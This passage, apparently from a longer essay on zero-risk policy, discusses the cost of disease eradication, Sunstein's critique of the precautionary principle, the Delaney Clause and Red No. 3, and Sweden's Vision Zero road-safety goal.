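The last part of a risk can also be the most expensive to remove. *From cervical cancer elimination to eradication of vaccine-type human papillomavirus* cites estimates for raising measles vaccination to 90% in hard-to-reach populations in Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Uganda, which still leaves one child in ten unvaccinated. Reaching each additional child cost roughly $27 to $38, compared with about $1 before, because vaccinators had to travel to remote areas and find children who were not on any register.

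Success is uncertain too. Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, argues that smallpox eradication was not inevitable and that the money was hard to raise despite the extraordinary return. A campaign with a return of 150 to 1 is worth trying even if its chance of success is only 1 in 100, but few projects offer a return that high.

The campaign to eradicate polio shows how delays can change the calculation. In 2004, Barrett reported that the campaign expected to reach zero cases by about 2005, and that ending vaccination would then save the world $1.5 billion a year. The campaign was supposed to take 12 years, but according to *Challenges to global measles eradication*, it was approaching the end of its third decade, with missed deadlines and cost overruns. At a 3% discount rate, a 20-year delay reduces the value of the eventual savings by about 45%, before counting the cost of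 the extra campaigning.

*Some lessons for malaria from the Global Polio Eradication Initiative* recounts that critics writing in *Science* in 2006 wanted to spend the money for polio eradication on better routine immunization instead. *Review of poliovirus modeling performed from 2000 to 2019* describes an analysis that found eradication better than control for both health and cost, provided that it was feasible in a reasonable time. The two sides could agree on the value of reaching zero and still disagree about whether the campaign would get there soon enough.

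Even after cases of a disease reach zero, someone has to verify that it is gone, which for eradication means worldwide surveillance. Polio is more complicated because the oral vaccine contains a weakened live virus that can itself spread and cause outbreaks. Duintjer Tebbens, Pallansch and colleagues (2015), in *An economic analysis of poliovirus risk management policy options for 2013–2052*, simulated what would happen after wild poliovirus was eradicated. In their simulations, continuing with the oral vaccine led to high costs, many cases or both, while stopping it carried a high probability of at least one outbreak.

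Ending a precaution can also expose people to other dangers. Smallpox vaccine protects against related viruses, and *Diagnostic and vaccination challenges in the PPR pre-eradication era* links the return of monkeypox partly to the end of smallpox vaccination. *The cost of disease eradication* adds that much of the world's population is now highly susceptible to smallpox if it is used as a biological weapon. These dangers are small compared with smallpox itself, which killed over a million people a year, but a planner who counts the savings from ending a precaution has to subtract the value of any other protection it gave.

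## Zero risk as a rule or goal in public policy

The planner in the two-city case decides how to spend one budget, but legislatures can settle such questions in advance by banning every product that carries a certain risk or by making zero deaths a national goal. People who defend these policies often appeal to the precautionary principle, a family of rules that call for action against possible harm before it is proven. Sunstein's *Laws of Fear* (2005) is the best-known attack on the principle.

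### Precautions that create risks

Sunstein's argument starts from the observation that precautions have dangers of their own, which he illustrated with new medicines in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2002). A government that demands long trials protects patients from harmful drugs, but some patients die waiting for drugs that would have saved them. Similarly, a country that gives up nuclear power for fear of an accident will probably burn more coal, which pollutes the air and warms the climate.

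Sunstein criticizes a strong version of the precautionary principle, which requires regulating anything that might harm people or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. Applied consistently, it forbids approving the drug early, because the drug may be harmful, and also forbids making patients wait, because waiting may kill them. Every option, including doing nothing, carries some possible risk, so the principle forbids them all. Sunstein therefore faults it for giving no guidance rather than for being too strict.

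Officials nevertheless treat the precautionary principle as a guide. Sunstein (2005) argues in *Behind the Precautionary Principle*, the book's second chapter, that they can do so only because they notice some risks and miss others. Loss aversion makes people mind a loss more than they value an equal gain, so they worry about a new drug's side effects and think less about its cures. A belief that nature is benign makes them suspicious of anything man-made. They judge a danger by how easily they can recall examples (the availability heuristic), which helps explain why flying frightens the public more than heat waves do. Probability neglect leads them to concentrate on the worst case, however unlikely. Many also overlook the side effects of regulation itself, which Sunstein calls system neglect.

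He proposes that regulators compare all the risks, usually through cost-benefit analysis, which puts a measure's expected gains and losses on a common scale. For example, by Sunstein's figures, lowering the US limit on arsenic in drinking water from 50 to 10 parts per billion would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as 6 lives or more than 100 annually. Each life saved would cost from about $2 million to $33 million. At an illustrative $10 million per life, the lower limit is worthwhile if it saves more than 20 lives a year. Someone who followed the strong principle and thought only about arsenic would adopt the lower limit however many lives it saved.

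### Probability neglect and the arsenic experiment

Probability neglect means reacting to how bad an outcome is while giving little weight to how likely it is, and it could make people want zero risk. In *Probability Neglect*, Sunstein suggests that people sort hazards into "safe" and "unsafe". If they do, cutting a risk from 4 in a million to 2 in a million leaves it in the "unsafe" category, and only eliminating it moves it to "safe".

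Sunstein asked 83 law students at the University of Chicago how much they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. He randomly assigned them to four groups. The risk was either 1 in 1,000,000 or 1 in 100,000, and the question either just mentioned cancer or described it as "very gruesome and intensely painful". Students chose from seven amounts, from $0 to "$800 or more". The table gives their average offers.

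| Cancer risk eliminated | Plain description | Gruesome description | Both descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $71.25 | $132.95 | $103.57 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $194.44 | $241.30 | $220.73 |

Eliminating a risk ten times as large should be worth roughly ten times as much, but the students offered only about twice as much. Sunstein also predicted that the gruesome description would make them less sensitive to probability. The larger risk raised the average offer by 173% ($123) with the plain description and by 81% ($108) with the gruesome one. That fits the prediction, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the dollar increases were close. The experiment gives good evidence that people underreact to probability, but little evidence that strong emotion makes this worse.

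The underreaction may instead reflect a certainty premium, like that of the Greensboro shoppers, because all four questions offered to bring the risk to zero. If every student added a fixed premium of about $91, whatever the size of the risk, plus $13 for each 1-in-a-million reduction, the answers would reproduce both overall averages, even though the $13 part is exactly proportional to probability. Two averages are not enough to establish whether students did this. Repeating the experiment with risks that fall but stay above zero would help to separate the two explanations.

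Sunstein has stronger evidence for the effect of emotion, from an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee. The median participant would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. When the threat was a short, painful electric shock, the amounts were $7 and $10.

### What the argument leaves standing

Sunstein accepts weak versions of the precautionary principle. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, for example, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. He also sees some regulation as insurance. Most people would rather lose $20 for certain than face a 1% chance of losing $1,980, although the gamble costs them 20 cents less on average.

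The charge of incoherence does not apply to a flat ban either. A law against any food additive that causes cancer in animals gives officials clear instructions, because it covers only additives and only cancer. It would paralyze them only if they had to apply the same test to the consequences of the ban, such as what people would eat instead. Sunstein himself says that societies can and do follow narrow precautionary rules for particular risks. Critics of such a rule have to argue that it costs too much or has bad side effects, which may be true of some bans but not others.

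His explanation of the principle's appeal also raises a question about his remedy, because if people habitually overlook possible outcomes, the officials who carry out a cost-benefit analysis may overlook them too. Clarke (2010), in *Cognitive bias and the precautionary principle*, criticizes the book's core argument from cognitive bias but proposes a way to repair it. One advantage of a written analysis is that officials have to list the outcomes they considered, so outsiders can point out what is missing.

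### Mistakes or values?

Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005), in *Fear of Democracy*, object that much of what Sunstein calls irrational fear expresses people's values. They argue that people form beliefs about risk that fit their vision of a good society, a tendency they call cultural cognition. Someone who puts individual freedom first, for instance, tends to see guns as safe, while an egalitarian tends to see industry as dangerous. Experts disagree for similar reasons. Handing decisions to experts who use cost-benefit analysis would therefore detach the law from the public's values as well as correct errors of fact.

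In *Misfearing*, Sunstein (2006) replied that cultural cognition results from bounded rationality (people's limited ability to process information) and is not an alternative to it. For example, social influence helps produce cultural differences in what people fear. In *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, Kahan and Slovic (2006) answered that a genuine commitment to democracy forbids dismissing popular views of risk in this way.

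The two sides agree more than this exchange suggests. In *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein writes that citizens' considered values should prevail in a democracy, and that government should resist only their factual errors. Kahan (2005) admits in *The Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein* that following public opinion on risk can be unjust when it imposes one group's way of life on another. He suggests that the dry language of cost-benefit analysis might keep such conflicts out of the law, though he is unsure whether that is reason enough to use it.

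Cultural values may explain why some people want the government to act on pollution and others on crime. They explain less about the two-city case, where every option spends the same money on the same hazard. Someone who hates pollution has no obvious reason to accept an extra case of cancer a year in exchange for one completely clean site. But environmentalists preferred zero more often than economists did, and some of them may value a clean site for its own sake. That would not be a factual error, but they would have to explain why it justifies the extra case.

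Mandel and Gathii (2006), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis Versus the Precautionary Principle*, accept that Sunstein's critique has merit but fault his remedies. They argue that he does not solve problems with cost-benefit analysis or with putting deliberative democracy into practice, and that he fails to bring social values into decisions about threats. They would recast the precautionary principle rather than abandon it. Sunstein had already conceded some of their criticism, warning that cost-benefit analysis can miss dangers that nobody can establish with certainty and does not show who gains and who loses.

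### The Delaney Clause

No country is cautious about everything. Sunstein points out that European governments have been stricter than the United States about genetically modified food, while the United States has been especially strict about food additives that cause cancer. The main reason is the Delaney Clause, which Congress added to the food law in 1958 and extended to color additives in 1960. It bars the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from approving an additive that causes cancer in people or animals, however small the risk at the amounts people eat.

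The clause covered more chemicals as science improved. Chemists learned to detect parts per billion where they had once measured parts per million, and toxicologists tested many more substances on animals. Chemicals that seep into food from packaging can count as additives, so the clause could now apply to traces that nobody would have found in 1958.

In the 1980s the FDA tried to make an exception for trivial risks. It approved two cosmetic dyes that caused cancer in animals because it estimated the lifetime risk to users at no more than 1 in 19 billion for Orange No. 17 and 1 in 9 million for Red No. 19. A federal appeals court ruled in *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987) that the Delaney Clause allowed no such exception. The clause treats the two dyes alike, but if all 240 million Americans of the time had faced those risks, Orange No. 17 would have had about a 1-in-80 chance of causing a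 single case of cancer, while Red No. 19 would have caused about 27 cases over a lifetime. Congress exempted pesticide residues in 1996, but the clause still covers additives.

On January 15, 2025, the FDA revoked its authorization of Red No. 3, a cherry-red dye used in candy, cakes and some medicines. Two studies had found cancer in male rats that ate large amounts of it. According to the FDA, the dye causes cancer in these rats through a hormonal mechanism that does not occur in humans, and people typically consume much less of it. The agency also said the available evidence did not support claims that the dye in food and medicines puts people at risk. It revoked the authorization because the Delaney Clause required it to. The FDA gave food makers until January 15, 2027, to stop using the dye and gave drug makers an extra year. In April 2025, the government asked food companies to remove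 it sooner.

By the FDA's account, the ban has no known health benefit, and reformulating products costs money. The ban would fail a cost-benefit analysis based on this evidence. But the loss is modest, because the dye only adds color and manufacturers have substitutes. Saccharin was a harder case because it was the only artificial sweetener on the US market when the FDA proposed to ban it in 1977, after tests on rats, and many people with diabetes relied on it. Congress blocked the ban and required a warning label instead. Scientists later concluded that the way saccharin causes tumors in rats does not apply to humans, and Congress dropped the label requirement in 2000.

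The best defense of the Delaney Clause is that it is easy to apply and hard to lobby against. The FDA only has to establish that an additive causes cancer in animals. Under a cost-benefit rule, it would also have to estimate how much people eat, how their bodies react and what the product is worth to them, and manufacturers could dispute each estimate. Such estimates can be very uncertain. Those for arsenic ranged from 6 to more than 100 lives.

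The clause's record supports this defense only in part. The saccharin industry and its customers took their case to Congress. The FDA banned Red No. 3 from cosmetics in 1990 but took another 35 years to ban it from food, so a strict rule did not guarantee quick enforcement. Banning only additives above a fixed lifetime risk, such as 1 in a million, would avoid the most pointless bans, though it would bring back some of the arguments over estimates. The flat rule makes most sense for products like dyes, where a mistaken ban does little harm.

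Cleanups under Superfund have drawn similar criticism, although the program does not demand zero risk. The Environmental Protection Agency generally aims for a lifetime cancer risk between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000. In *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993), Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, described a dispute over spending another $9.3 million to burn soil at a site in New Hampshire. The site was a swamp where no children played, and it was already clean enough for children to eat small amounts of its dirt on 70 days a year. Burning the soil would have raised that to 245 days.

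### Zero as a goal

In 1997, Sweden's parliament adopted a different kind of zero policy, Vision Zero, with the long-term goal that nobody should be killed or seriously injured in road traffic. Critics call the goal irrational because no country with cars is likely to reach it. Rosencrantz, Edvardsson and Hansson (2007), in *Vision Zero*, assessed the goal for precision, evaluability, approachability and motivity (the power to motivate), and concluded that it is not irrational.

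Sweden's goal of eliminating road deaths and serious injuries is precise but has no deadline, so the government adds interim targets with dates. Officials can evaluate progress by counting deaths and serious injuries, although the result is unclear if one falls while the other rises. The goal is approachable if a country can get meaningfully closer to it, even if it never reaches zero. Its motivity, or ability to motivate people, is the hardest to judge. Psychologists have found that more ambitious goals generally lead to more effort, but people may give up if a goal seems hopeless.

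Sweden has come closer to zero road deaths. In 1997, 541 people died on its roads. In 2020, 204 did, which met the interim target of at most 220, although the pandemic had reduced traffic that year. Progress has since stalled, with 229 deaths in 2023 and about 210 in 2024. The target for 2030 is at most 133. The decline does not prove that aiming for zero works better than aiming for a low number, since road deaths also fell in many countries without a zero goal.

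Rune Elvik, a Norwegian road-safety researcher, warned in 1999 that pursuing zero road deaths could increase deaths overall, because expensive safety measures make a society poorer and poorer societies have higher death rates. Defenders of Vision Zero reply that the link between income and mortality is too poorly understood to support such a calculation. A simpler version of the objection, that money spent on roads might save more lives in hospitals, does not depend on that link. Defenders accept that governments have to compromise, and regard each compromise as temporary. The goal is therefore compatible with a limited budget, but governments cannot use it to decide how large the road budget should be.

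Other critics object to particular measures. Some regard alcohol interlocks, which stop a car from starting if the driver has been drinking, as paternalistic. This objection is weak because drunk drivers also endanger other people. A more serious complaint concerns enforcement in New York. The researcher Do Jun Lee found that in 2017 police enforcing the city's version of Vision Zero confiscated 923 electric bikes from delivery workers, most of them immigrants, though such bikes caused few injuries. This finding justifies changing how the city enforces the policy but not giving up the goal.

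A planner can aim for zero without choosing the zero-risk option. If she wants to end landfill cancers in both cities but can afford only one of the cleanups for now, the one that leaves 6 cases gets her closer to that goal than the one that leaves 7. Taking the most effective measures first also prevents more cases in the meantime. Swedish road planners already reason this way when they replace traffic lights with roundabouts, which tend to cause more crashes but far fewer deaths and serious injuries. Claes Tingvall, one of the architects of Vision Zero, wrote in 1997 that planners must take every opportunity to save lives unless a more cost-effective measure would bring the same safety benefit.

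A zero goal can still lead to zero-risk choices if officials measure progress badly. If they count towns without any deaths, rather than deaths across the whole country, they have a reason to spend money on small towns that are already nearly safe instead of where it would prevent the most deaths.
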